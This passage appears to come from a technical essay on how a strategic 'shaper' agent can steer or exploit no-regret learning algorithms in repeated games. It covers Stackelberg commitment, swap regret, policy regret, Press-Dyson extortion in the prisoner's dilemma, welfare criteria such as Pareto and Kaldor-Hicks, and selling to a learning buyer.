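Raising p by 0.1 increases the shaper's payoff by 0.1 and reduces the learner's by 0.2. Above 2/3, the learner switches to Left and the shaper gets at most 2. The shaper therefore does best by committing to a p just under 2/3. Its Stackelberg value is 11/3 (about 3.67), and the learner gets about 0.67.

This is also the learner's security payoff. If the learner plays Left with probability q, it gets q against Up and 2(1 − q) against Down, and the smaller of the two is largest at q = 2/3, where both equal 2/3.

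| Shaper's commitment | Shaper | Learner | Total | Learner compared with Nash | Learner compared with security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Up (the equilibrium) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Always Down | 3 | 2 | 5 | +1 | +1.33 |
| Up half the time | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Up just under 2/3 of the time | 3.67 | 0.67 | 4.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

Both players are better off than at the equilibrium as long as the shaper plays Up less than half the time. When it plays Up between half and two thirds of the time, its gain comes partly at the learner's expense. At the shaper's best commitment, the learner gets a third less than its Nash payoff, so the shaper is exploitative if the criterion is that nobody should be worse off than at equilibrium. The same commitment is an improvement if the criterion is the total payoff, which rises from 3 to 4.33. If the baseline is the security payoffs instead,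 the shaper meets both criteria, since it gets more than its security payoff of 2 and the learner gets no less than its own.

The shaper always follows the same policy of maximising its own payoff. This leaves the learner better off than at equilibrium if the shaper can only commit to a single action, but worse off if the shaper has the finer control of committing to a mixed strategy.

### Steering a no-regret learner

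A shaper can seldom announce a binding commitment, but against a learner it can play the same mixed strategy every round until the learner adapts. Deng and colleagues proved that this lets the shaper secure an average payoff as close to its Stackelberg value as it likes against any no-regret learner, given a long enough run. The result requires only the mild condition that none of the learner's actions is redundant.

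The proof has the shaper give up a small amount of payoff so that the learner strictly prefers the action the shaper wants. In the game above, if the shaper plays Up 66% of the time, the learner expects 0.68 from Right and 0.66 from Left, so each round of Left adds 0.02 to its regret. A no-regret learner can therefore play Left in only a vanishing share of rounds. In the long run, the shaper averages 3.66 per round and the learner 0.68. The learner has adapted correctly to the shaper, as its guarantee requires, but ends up worse off than at the equilibrium.

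Whether a shaper can get more than this depends on the learner and on the game. Deng and colleagues showed that it can in some games against a *mean-based* learner, which almost never plays an action whose total past reward is well below another's. Several standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. In Deng and colleagues' example game below, the shaper again picks the row and ε is a very small positive number.

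| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper would like to play Bottom against Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. The shaper's Stackelberg value is 0. Against a mean-based learner, it can play Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, while Middle builds up a deficit. After the switch, Left soon falls behind and the learner moves to Right, whose cumulative payoff is still 0. Middle is now the better reply and gains 1 per round, but making up its deficit takes the whole second half. The shaper collects 2 per round for nearly half the game and averages about 1.

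The learner averages about 0. Its security payoff is 0, and it would also have got 0 if the shaper had stuck to its Stackelberg strategy. The Nash baseline is ambiguous because Top-Left, with payoffs (0, ε), and Bottom-Middle, with payoffs (−2, 1), are both equilibria. The learner has lost almost nothing relative to the first but 1 per round relative to the second.

A stricter kind of regret picks up the learner's mistake. *Swap regret* lets the comparison replace each of the learner's actions by a different one. If a_t and c_t are the actions of the shaper and the learner in round t, r is the learner's reward and π is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action, then

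SwapRegret(T) = max_π Σ_t [ r(a_t, π(c_t)) − r(a_t, c_t) ]

No single action would have earned the learner much more than 0 over the whole game, so its ordinary regret is negligible. But in nearly every round in which the learner played Right, Middle would have earned it 1, so its swap regret is close to T/2.

The shaper cannot average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a *no-swap-regret learner*, whose swap regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the rounds where the learner plays a given action, that action must be almost a best reply to the shaper's average play, or swapping it would have raised the learner's payoff. The shaper therefore does about as well in those rounds as if it had committed to that average play and the learner had best-responded, which yields at most the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues also proved that ordinary no-regret is enough for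 this bound when the learner has only two actions, so in the two-by-two game no shaper can keep its average above 3.67 against a no-regret learner.

The learner also has two actions in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If it measures its regret against single actions, it must defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds. This protects it from exploitation but also prevents the shaper from leading it to lasting cooperation, and both end up with payoffs of about −2.

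### The leader's gain and the learner's loss

Hartline calls a learning algorithm *manipulable* if in some game a leader can keep its average payoff above its Stackelberg value by an amount that doesn't vanish. Mean-based algorithms are manipulable and no-swap-regret algorithms are not. The definition measures only what the leader gains, so it doesn't test whether a learner is open to exploitation.

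In the games above, the shaper's gain and the learner's loss can be far apart. In the three-column game, manipulation earns the shaper an extra 1 per round and gives the learner the same payoff as the Stackelberg outcome. In the two-by-two game, a no-swap-regret learner passes Hartline's test but still gets a third less than its equilibrium payoff, because the Stackelberg outcome is bad for it. Another of Hartline's examples has a leader who gets 1 at Up-Left and nothing elsewhere, and a follower who gets ε at Up-Right and nothing elsewhere. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0, since any chance of Up makes Right the better reply. If ε is 0.01, a follower that is slow to leave Left loses 0.01 per round while the leader gains 1. Hartline uses the game to show how slowly a leader's advantage can disappear, but it also shows that a leader can gain a large advantage while the learner loses almost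 nothing.

Designers of shapers have good reason to keep the Stackelberg value as a target, because the Stackelberg strategy is easy to compute when the payoffs are known, whereas Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that near-optimal sequences of actions are hard to plan. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) still uses the Stackelberg value as its benchmark, with the caveat that a shaper may be able to do better against learners with only the ordinary no-regret guarantee.

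A shaper can't always reach its Stackelberg value, however. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, consider a shaper that doesn't know the learner's payoffs. Earlier work had shown that, against a mean-based learner, such a shaper may need a number of rounds exponential in the number of the learner's actions to get near its Stackelberg value. They therefore propose a weaker benchmark, a commitment that no small adjustment would improve much. With two or more learners, the shaper is no longer guaranteed its Stackelberg value. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, constructs a game in which two no-regret learners fall into a three-step cycle that gives the third player −1/3 per round, although that player's Stackelberg value is 0 even if the learners always choose the equilibrium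 it likes least.

These results concern how much a shaper can get and how much effort that takes. They don't provide a new baseline for the learner, whose payoff in general-sum games has to be calculated separately.

### How a learner can fall below its security payoff

A player that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma gets at least −2, and one that tosses a fair coin in matching pennies averages 0, whatever the partner does. A learner can get less than these payoffs because it doesn't start with the safe strategy and a shaper can lead it away from that strategy later.

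In the long run, a shaper cannot hold a no-regret learner's average payoff below its minimax payoff. Against the shaper's overall mix of actions, some single action would have earned the learner at least its minimax payoff on average, and the learner does nearly as well as the best single action. Its average can fall below the minimax payoff by at most its regret per round, though this can be substantial over a finite number of rounds.

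Matching pennies shows how the shortfall arises. Suppose the learner, who wins by matching, uses exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm that plays each action with probability proportional to e^(η × its total past payoff), where η is the step size. The shaper alternates between heads and tails. In the first round the learner plays both actions with equal probability and averages 0. After seeing heads, it plays heads with probability tanh(η) higher than tails, but the shaper now plays tails, so the learner loses tanh(η) on average. The two actions' total payoffs are then equal again, and the cycle repeats. The learner therefore averages −tanh(η)/2 per round, or about −0.05 when η is 0.1.

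Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, found a gain of exactly this size for the shaper in one zero-sum game and proved that similar alternation works in a wide class of such games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, extended the analysis to a family of algorithms that includes online gradient descent. They distinguished two ways for a shaper to earn more than the value of the game. The shaper can play a fixed safe strategy and profit while the learner is still abandoning bad actions, for a total gain proportional to 1/η. It can also keep the learner moving, as in matching pennies, for a total gain proportional to ηT over T rounds.

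A slow learner suffers more from the first and a fast one from the second. A learner that knows T can balance them with a step size of about 1/√T, and its total loss then grows like √T. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) found in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* that, under suitable conditions, noisy payoffs and shrinking step sizes do not protect the learner, and the shaper can still gain a total of order √T. The gain per round shrinks towards zero, so the long-run guarantee still holds, but the gain may matter a good deal over a few hundred rounds. Because these games are zero-sum, the shaper's surplus measures the learner's loss.

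*No Coin Left Behind* also shows that if both players could adjust continuously, the shaper's total payoff would depend only on where the learner's accumulated scores started and ended. Leading the learner through a cycle that returned those scores to their starting point would then gain the shaper nothing beyond the value of the game. The shaper profits from such a cycle only because the learner responds with a delay, moving in discrete steps and always playing a strategy fitted to the past.

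The naive learners in shaping experiments have less protection because they often keep a fixed step size, play a stretch of rounds before each update, and meet the shaper for a limited number of updates. Suppose a naive learner in the reference prisoner's dilemma adjusts a single probability of cooperating, c, and has already learned to always cooperate. If the shaper then alternates stretches of stingy reciprocity with stretches of plain defection, the learner gets −2 + 0.2c in the first kind and −2 − c in the second. While c is close to 1, the learner averages about −2.4 and the shaper about −0.3.

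This can't last, because a stretch of defection lowers c five times as much as a stretch of reciprocity raises it. But if the learner's steps are only 0.01 down and 0.002 up, c is still about 0.6 after 100 stretches. Over those stretches, the learner averages about −2.3 and the shaper about −0.6. M-FOS, which also alternated between extortion-like play and defection, produced the same rounded figures in Khan and colleagues' experiments, though its schedule was more complicated.

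The shaper earned −0.6 per round, slightly less than the roughly −0.5 it could have approached by committing to a policy for the whole repeated game. It gained nothing over the Stackelberg value, so by that criterion it did not manipulate the learner. But the learner would have earned 0.3 more per round by defecting in every round, and under the shaper's best commitment the learner would have stayed at about −2.

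## Comparison with the best the learner could have had

A learner can do better with a shaper than with a naive partner, stay above its security payoff, and still get much less than it might have had. What it might have had depends on what the comparison holds fixed. The baseline could be any of these:

- what the best single action would have earned against the moves the shaper actually made
- what the best policy would have earned, given how the shaper would have reacted to it
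- what the learner would have earned by committing to a policy and leaving the shaper to adapt
- the highest feasible payoff that leaves the shaper its security payoff
- the highest feasible payoff of all

Extortion makes a good test case, because these baselines disagree widely about it.

### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force the two long-run payoffs onto a straight line, whatever the other player does. In the reference prisoner's dilemma, an extorter's line is

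u_S + 2 = k(u_L + 2), with k greater than 1

Each side of the equation contains a player's gain over mutual defection, and k is the extortion factor. Press and Dyson's proof covers every prisoner's dilemma and works by making a certain determinant vanish. The reference game allows a shorter argument, because cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. If x_S and x_L are the shares of rounds in which the shaper and the learner cooperate, then

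u_S + 2 = 2x_L − x_S and u_L + 2 = 2x_S − x_L

Suppose the shaper cooperates with probability p after the learner has cooperated and never after it has defected. Their long-run cooperation rates then satisfy x_S = p·x_L, so the shaper gains (2 − p)x_L and the learner gains (2p − 1)x_L. The ratio of these gains doesn't depend on x_L, so the learner can change their size but not their ratio, even with a cleverer strategy or a longer memory. If p is above 1/2, the learner's gain grows with x_L, so its best response is to cooperate in every round, which also maximizes the shaper's gain.

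A factor of k = 3 requires p = 5/7. Once the learner always cooperates, the shaper cooperates in five rounds out of seven and averages −5/7 (about −0.71). The learner gets −1 in those five rounds and −3 in the other two, for an average of −11/7 (about −1.57). The stingy reciprocator, with p = 0.6, has k = 7. At k = 1 the shaper always returns cooperation, which is tit-for-tat. As k grows, p falls towards 1/2 and the learner's gain approaches zero.

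Press and Dyson imagined the victim as an "evolutionary" player, one that adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering the other player's strategy. This is close to a naive learner. Even if such a player starts by always defecting, its gradient points towards cooperation, because the extorter reciprocates more than half the time. In simulations with an extortion factor of 5 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players that climbed their own gradient always reached full cooperation, though Press and Dyson had no proof that every path leads there. The players ended with 1.59 per round and the extorter with 3.94, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each 3.

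### What regret measures against a shaper that reacts

If we hold the extorter's moves fixed, a learner that always defected would have earned 0 in five of every seven rounds and −2 in the others, an average of −0.57. The extorted learner's regret is therefore 1.0 per round. This is the regret used in the earlier sections, which researchers call *external regret* to distinguish it from other kinds.

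But this extorter, like the tit-for-tat partner considered earlier, would not have kept cooperating with a constant defector. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call the comparison behind external regret "not a feasible situation" when the opponent reacts, and propose *policy regret* instead. Let a_t(π) and c_t(π) be the moves that the shaper and the learner would have made in round t if the learner had followed policy π from the start. Then

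PolicyRegret(T) = max_π Σ_t r(a_t(π), c_t(π)) − Σ_t r(a_t, c_t)

Arora and colleagues mostly take π to be a single action repeated in every round, while later work allows policies that respond to the history. The extorted learner has zero policy regret under either definition, because constant defection would have brought it −2 and no policy, even one that responds to the history, does better against this shaper than full cooperation.

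Here, a learner that cooperates in a share x of the rounds has external regret of x per round and policy regret of (3/7)(1 − x), so it cannot make both small. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, 2018) proved that the two measures can conflict in online learning, but that the conflict disappears between self-interested players who all use algorithms of a certain broad class. This result doesn't cover extortion because, as Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, it assumes that the opponents' strategies are insensitive to recent moves, which rules out both extorters and tit-for-tat players. Their version of policy regret lets opponents respond to recent play and lets the comparison policy change over time. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have regret that grows more slowly than T.

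Policy regret is the better measure of how well a learner has responded to its partner, but it is a poor test of the partner. A learner that always cooperates earns −1 with tit-for-tat and −1.57 with the extorter, yet its policy regret is zero with both. Its external regret is also the same with both, at 1.0 per round.

A learner can also have high policy regret without anyone having profited. Suppose a partner cooperates until the learner's first defection and then defects forever. A learner that tries defection once has policy regret of about 1 per round, although the partner also ends up with −2 per round. Arora and colleagues used a similar opponent, whose later behaviour depends entirely on the player's first action, to prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent.

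They also showed that low policy regret is achievable if the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds. The learner repeats each action for a block longer than the opponent's memory and treats the block's average payoff as one observation. Our extorter remembers one round. With blocks of 50 rounds, the learner would average about −1.6 from cooperating and about −2 from defecting, so it would settle on cooperation. A learner that keeps its policy regret low is therefore an ideal target for extortion.

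### Extorting a model that adapts within an episode

Weis and colleagues trained a second agent to extort a frozen sequence model that had this weakness. Their games lasted 100 rounds, and every payoff was 2 higher than in the reference table, so mutual defection gave each player 0 and mutual cooperation gave each player 1. They had trained the model, a recurrent network, against randomly drawn partners, each defined by five fixed probabilities of cooperating, without giving it the partner's identity. Its ability to adapt keeps policy regret low against a partner with a fixed rule.

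Weis and colleagues call the result of the extortion "unfair cooperation". They ran the experiment with two training methods. With A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the extorter earned about 1.25 per round. Given the game's payoffs, the learner could then have earned at most 0.5, half of what it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With their own method, in which the network simulates how the game might continue and favours the actions that turn out well, the extorter earned about 0.9.

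Weis and colleagues describe the extorter as maximising its reward at the learner's expense, which fits the A2C result when mutual cooperation is the baseline. With the other method, the extorter earned more than the learner, but both earned less than they would have under mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues suggest that the results differed either because the A2C learner was easier to exploit or because A2C produced a better exploiter. The figure of 1.25 is therefore specific to that pair of agents.

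When Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, both within games and through the updates between games. At least some of these agents could therefore reach mutual cooperation, although some A2C pairs later fell back into defection. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) likewise reports that, in simulations of evolving populations, banning extortionate strategies lowered the average payoff at every population size. Extorters can spread among players who always defect, and once they have spread, cooperating becomes advantageous.

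### What the learner could get by committing

Policy regret lets the shaper's moves change but keeps its rule the same. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines the adversary by a fixed map from the learner's recent policies to the adversary's next one. If the shaper might revise its rule, the learner can also refuse by defecting, which lowers its own payoff by 0.43 per round and the shaper's by 1.29. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusal can benefit the learner only if the shaper notices it. If the shaper has "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, the learner lowers its own payoff for no gain.

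*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* provides some evidence from experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortion earned the programs more than a generous strategy did when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than mutual cooperation pays. It makes sense for people to give in to a program that won't change its strategy, but the finding combines a long game with the subjects' knowledge that they faced a computer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

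If the learner could commit and the shaper had to adapt, the learner could run the extortion itself in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It would earn −0.71 with a factor of 3, and with larger factors its payoff would approach −0.5 while the shaper's fell towards −2. The learner cannot earn more than −0.5 without pushing the shaper below its security payoff. In long repeated games, a player who commits can generally get arbitrarily close to the highest payoff that leaves the other player its security payoff, by using the same threat of punishment as in the folk theorem.

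In a single round, the two can differ widely. In the two-by-two game of the previous section, the shaper's best commitment left the learner with about 0.67. If the learner committed instead, the shaper would play Up whatever the learner chose, and the learner could get no more than 1. Down-Right would give the learner 2 and the shaper 3, which is more than the shaper's security payoff of 2, but the learner cannot bring it about by committing in a single round.

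Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) asked in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* when a player would do better to commit than to keep its regret low. In the following game, one of their examples, the partner chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and the partner's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
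| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |

If both players keep their swap regret low, the learner earns 0. It would prefer to play Left against Bottom, but the partner responds to Left with Top, which gives the learner 0. If the learner commits to Right, the partner responds with Bottom and the learner earns 1. Its external regret is then 1 per round, because Left would have earned 2 against Bottom. The learner is therefore better off with regret than without it, while the partner earns 2 at both Top-Left and Bottom-Right. The learner does better still, earning almost 5/3, if it commits to playing Left just under two thirds of the time and Right otherwise.

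Brown and colleagues also showed that in this game a learner facing a no-swap-regret partner never loses in the long run by relaxing its own guarantee from low swap regret to low external regret, and sometimes gains up to 1 per round. They proved that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (an equilibrium in which nobody randomises), at least one of two no-swap-regret learners would gain by switching to its best commitment. Zero-sum games are an exception, because commitment in them earns no more than equilibrium play.

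These results make the learner's best commitment an awkward baseline for judging exploitation. In the three-by-three game above, the learner ends up almost 5/3 short of that baseline even when its partner is another learner and neither shapes the other, so the shortfall comes from the learner's own algorithm.

### Choosing a learner before knowing the shaper

All these comparisons use hindsight about one particular shaper, but a learner usually has to choose its algorithm without knowing which shaper it will face. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies this choice. The learner knows its own payoffs but not the shaper's. It commits to an algorithm, which the shaper observes before choosing the strategy that maximizes its own long-run payoff. One algorithm *Pareto-dominates* another if the learner's long-run payoff per round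 is at least as high for every possible set of shaper payoffs and higher for at least one. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

Each learning algorithm can be represented by a menu, the set of action-pair frequencies that a shaper could bring about against it. These frequencies determine both players' average payoffs, and the shaper picks the ones it prefers. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the learner always defects, the shaper can vary only its own rate of cooperation. A shaper with the usual payoffs never cooperates, which leaves the learner with −2. If the learner plays tit-for-tat, both sides cooperate equally often, and the same shaper chooses full cooperation, which gives each player −1. But if the shaper's payoffs make it want to cooperate regardless, the defector earns 0 and the tit-for-tat learner only −1, so neither algorithm dominates the other.

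Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that several of the most popular no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights (also called exponential weights), are dominated in large classes of games. All no-swap-regret algorithms are Pareto-optimal and offer the shaper the same menu, but infinitely many other algorithms are also Pareto-optimal. A no-regret menu with finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal exactly when its worst outcomes for the learner are the same as those on the no-swap-regret menu. A designer can therefore add outcomes that might suit both sides, as long as they don't change which outcomes are worst for the learner.

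The extra outcomes can help or hurt the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which the learner and the shaper both gain because the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) describes an earlier result on auctions, in which a seller can take the full value of the trade from a buyer who uses multiplicative weights, more than it could get from a strategic buyer.

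If a learner's algorithm is dominated, the learner could have chosen another that did at least as well against every shaper. If it is Pareto-optimal, any algorithm that would have done better against this shaper would have done worse against some other shaper. Judging the learner's choice by this standard is fairer than judging it in hindsight. But the standard doesn't settle whether the shaper exploited the learner, since the auction seller still took everything even though the buyer could have used a safer algorithm.

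### Where to set the limit

The table shows what each baseline implies for a learner that always cooperates, whether with the extorter or with tit-for-tat. It also includes mutual cooperation as a candidate baseline. The learner earned −1.57 with the extorter and −1 with tit-for-tat, and the shortfall is the baseline minus those earnings.

| Baseline | With the extorter (k = 3) | Shortfall | With tit-for-tat | Shortfall |
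|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, given the shaper's reactions | −1.57 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Mutual cooperation | −1 | 0.57 | −1 | 0 |
| Best single action against the recorded moves | −0.57 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best payoff that leaves the shaper its security payoff | −0.5 | 1.07 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| Highest payoff of all | 0 | 1.57 | 0 | 1.00 |

If exploitation means leaving the learner with less than its highest possible payoff, then every partner exploits it except one that always cooperates while the learner always defects, which earns that partner −3 per round. Any agreement in which the learner gives something up would then be exploitation, so the definition does not distinguish extortion from tit-for-tat.

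A natural first limit on the benchmark is to guarantee the shaper its security payoff, since it could get that much by ignoring the learner and defecting. The benchmark is still too demanding, because the shaper would have to give the learner the entire gain from cooperating. A tit-for-tat partner would count as an exploiter because it leaves the learner 0.5 short of its best. The learner would count as one too, since the tit-for-tat player is just as far below its own best. Both players cannot get −0.5 at once, because their payoffs would total −1 and the highest total in the game is −2.

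Policy regret is at the other extreme. It takes the shaper's rule as given, so a shaper with an extortion factor of 1,000 passes as long as the learner responds well. That may be the right standard for advising the learner, but judging shaping requires judging the shaper's choice of rule.

Mutual cooperation is a better baseline in this game. Both players can have it at once, and it separates tit-for-tat from every degree of extortion. Press also argues for it in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), a discussion on the website Edge. He notes that each player can fix the other's score, and suggests that two players who understand this could agree to set each other's at the mutual-cooperation payoff. In the reference game, a player can do this by always cooperating after the other cooperates and cooperating half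 the time after it defects. The other's gain over mutual defection is then exactly 1, however often it cooperates, so it cannot do better by breaking the agreement. Using Press and Dyson's formulas, a player can fix the other's payoff anywhere from −2 to −1, but no higher.

This limit depends on the game having an obvious outcome that treats the players alike. In the earlier two-by-two game, Down-Right gives the shaper 3 and the learner 2, and the shaper could fairly object that its best commitment would give it 3.67. Choosing a limit there means deciding how much the shaper may keep, and the payoff table alone is not enough to decide that.

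A more modest limit would count only what the shaper could have given the learner without lowering its own payoff. By that standard, the extorter in our example has withheld nothing, because no feasible outcome gives the learner more than −1.57 while the extorter keeps its −0.71. Moving to mutual cooperation would raise the learner's payoff by 0.57 but lower the extorter's by 0.29.

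## The Pareto, utilitarian and individual-rationality tests

Whether mutual cooperation is a better outcome than that extortion depends on the welfare test. The Pareto test cannot rank the two, because switching from either one to the other makes someone worse off. Total payoff is 0.29 higher under mutual cooperation, so it is better by the utilitarian test.

### The tests as formulas

As before, u = (u_S, u_L) is the outcome and b = (b_S, b_L) is the baseline. The security payoffs are v = (v_S, v_L), and F is the set of feasible payoff pairs.

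| Test | The outcome u passes if | What the test needs besides u |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto improvement | u_S ≥ b_S and u_L ≥ b_L, at least one of them strictly | a baseline |
| Pareto efficiency | no u′ in F is a Pareto improvement on u | the feasible set |
| Higher total | u_S + u_L > b_S + b_L | a baseline |
| Highest feasible total | u_S + u_L ≥ u′_S + u′_L for every u′ in F | the feasible set |
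| Individual rationality | u_S ≥ v_S and u_L ≥ v_L | the security payoffs |

Only the tests for a Pareto improvement and for a higher total need a counterfactual baseline, so only their results can change when an experimenter swaps one control for another. The other tests rely on the payoff table, including individual rationality, which compares the outcome with a benchmark fixed by the game.

Every Pareto improvement raises the total payoff, and every outcome with the highest feasible total is Pareto efficient. Neither statement holds in reverse, as the reference prisoner's dilemma shows. The baseline here is mutual defection, which gives each player their security payoff of −2.

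| Play | Payoffs | Pareto improvement | Efficient | Higher total | Highest total | Individually rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cooperates at random half the time | −1.5, −1.5 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Shaper defects, learner cooperates | 0, −3 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Extortion with a factor of 3 | −0.71, −1.57 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mutual cooperation | −1, −1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

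Random cooperation improves on the baseline but is not efficient, because mutual cooperation would give both players 0.5 more. When the shaper defects on a learner that always cooperates, the outcome does not improve on the baseline. It is still efficient, because efficiency requires only that nothing can raise the learner's payoff from −3 without lowering the shaper's from 0.

Trained shapers also produce inefficient outcomes. In *The Danger Of Arrogance*, Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) paired a shaper with a naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The shaper's average payoff was −0.73 and the learner's was −1.98, about what the learner would have received with another naive learner. The learner could have received as much as −1.54 without reducing the shaper's payoff.

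In this prisoner's dilemma, each cooperative move adds a net 1 to the total payoff, whoever makes it. Testing a shaping episode for a higher total therefore amounts to counting cooperative moves, which is again a way of judging actions. This is why the second row passes, although its learner earns the lowest payoff in the game.

### Gains on one side, losses on the other

The Pareto test depends only on whether each player prefers the outcome to the baseline. Because it does not weigh one player's gain against another's loss, it often gives no ranking. For example, if payoffs move from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.2), neither the change nor its reversal is a Pareto improvement.

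The utilitarian criterion ranks every pair of outcomes, but it assumes that one unit of payoff counts the same for both players. In the example, the total falls from 2 to 1.7, so the change fails. If all the shaper's payoffs are multiplied by ten, the same change goes from (10, 1) to (15, 0.2), the total rises from 11 to 15.2, and the change passes. It passes for any multiplier above 1.6, the ratio of the learner's loss to the shaper's original gain. Rescaling does not affect the Pareto result, since the shaper still gains and the learner still loses. It does not affect the individual-rationality result either, because the shaper's security payoff grows by the same factor as its other payoffs.

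Nothing in the theory of the game rules out multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant. A shaper that maximises ten times its payoff ranks its policies as before, so best replies, equilibria and Stackelberg strategies stay the same. Observing how the agents play therefore cannot reveal the right scale. For a naive learner, though, the multiplier acts like a larger step size, which affects how fast it learns. Adding a constant, by contrast, does not affect comparisons of totals, because it shifts the outcome and the baseline equally.

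The choice of scale can even change which outcome is the utilitarian ideal. In the reference prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff. But if the shaper's payoffs are multiplied by more than two, the total is highest when the shaper always defects and the learner always cooperates.

The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* recounts that nineteenth-century utilitarians thought utility could be measured like weight and added up across people. Most twentieth-century economists gave up this view because nobody could say how to scale one person's utility against another's.

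In most shaping experiments, the games are symmetric and the experimenters assigned the same payoffs to both players, so weighting their rewards equally is the natural convention. It is still only a convention, and it gives no guidance when the two sides have different roles and their rewards measure different things.

### Could the winner pay the loser?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge changes that help some people and hurt others, without comparing one person's utility with another's. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread.

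If the players can transfer payoff one for one, as with money, this is equivalent to the higher-total test. Suppose the shaper pays the learner t = b_L − u_L, which returns the learner to its baseline. The shaper keeps u_S + u_L − b_L, which exceeds b_S only if the total has risen. In the two-by-two game used earlier to compare equilibrium baselines, the shaper's best commitment raised its payoff from 2 to 3.67 and lowered the learner's from 1 to 0.67. The shaper could have paid the learner 0.33 and kept 3.33.

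An obvious objection is that the test doesn't require the shaper to compensate the learner. If the shaper did, the outcome would be (3.33, 1), an ordinary Pareto improvement that needs no special test. Otherwise the learner gets 0.67, and it doesn't benefit from the fact that it could have had 1. Kaldor accepted that the test leaves this open, since he regarded whether to compensate the landlords as a political question. Hicks didn't insist on compensation either, though The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law notes that he wanted reformers to be more explicit about which compensation would be appropriate.

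Defenders of the utilitarian test sometimes argue that, over many changes that each raise the total, those who lose from one will gain from another, and everybody ends up ahead. This argument has some force for citizens who live through a long series of reforms, but much less for a learner that meets only one shaper or is always the learner.

The argument also requires a means of compensation. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can approve both a change and its reversal when the change brings more of one good and less of another, and the winners would have to compensate the losers in goods. This cannot happen with a single transferable good. Most games in the shaping literature have no money, so a player can transfer payoff only through its moves.

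In the prisoner's dilemma, those moves are a very effective way to compensate the learner. A shaper that always defects against a cooperating learner could bring the learner's average payoff back to −2 by cooperating in half the rounds, and its own average would still be −0.5. The possibility of compensation hardly excuses such a shaper, because it could have cooperated in any round and did not.

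### Selling to a buyer that learns

The utilitarian criterion is easiest to apply in an auction, because both sides' payoffs are in money. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for the item changes from round to round. In the main example, the value is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so it averages 1/2. The seller knows these odds but not the value in any particular round.

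A seller who posts one fixed price earns at most 1/4 per round. The buyer learns to bid with a mean-based algorithm, which chooses bids by their total past payoff, tracked separately for each value the buyer may place on the item. The buyer can bid 0, which costs nothing and wins nothing, or bid 1, which wins the item. The seller can exploit the algorithm by making a winning bid free in the first half of the game and charging 1 for it in the second half.

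- When the value is 1, bidding 1 never loses money, so the buyer bids 1 throughout.
- When the value is 1/2, bidding 1 gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second. The accumulated gain runs out only in the last round, so the buyer keeps bidding 1 and ends with nothing.
- When the value is 1/4, bidding 1 gains 1/4 per round and then loses 3/4. The gain runs out two thirds of the way through the game, and the buyer switches to bidding 0.

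The seller's revenue averages 1/3 per round, all of it from the second half. The buyer overpays in that half because it judges the bid by its results over all rounds, including the earlier free rounds that made it look good.

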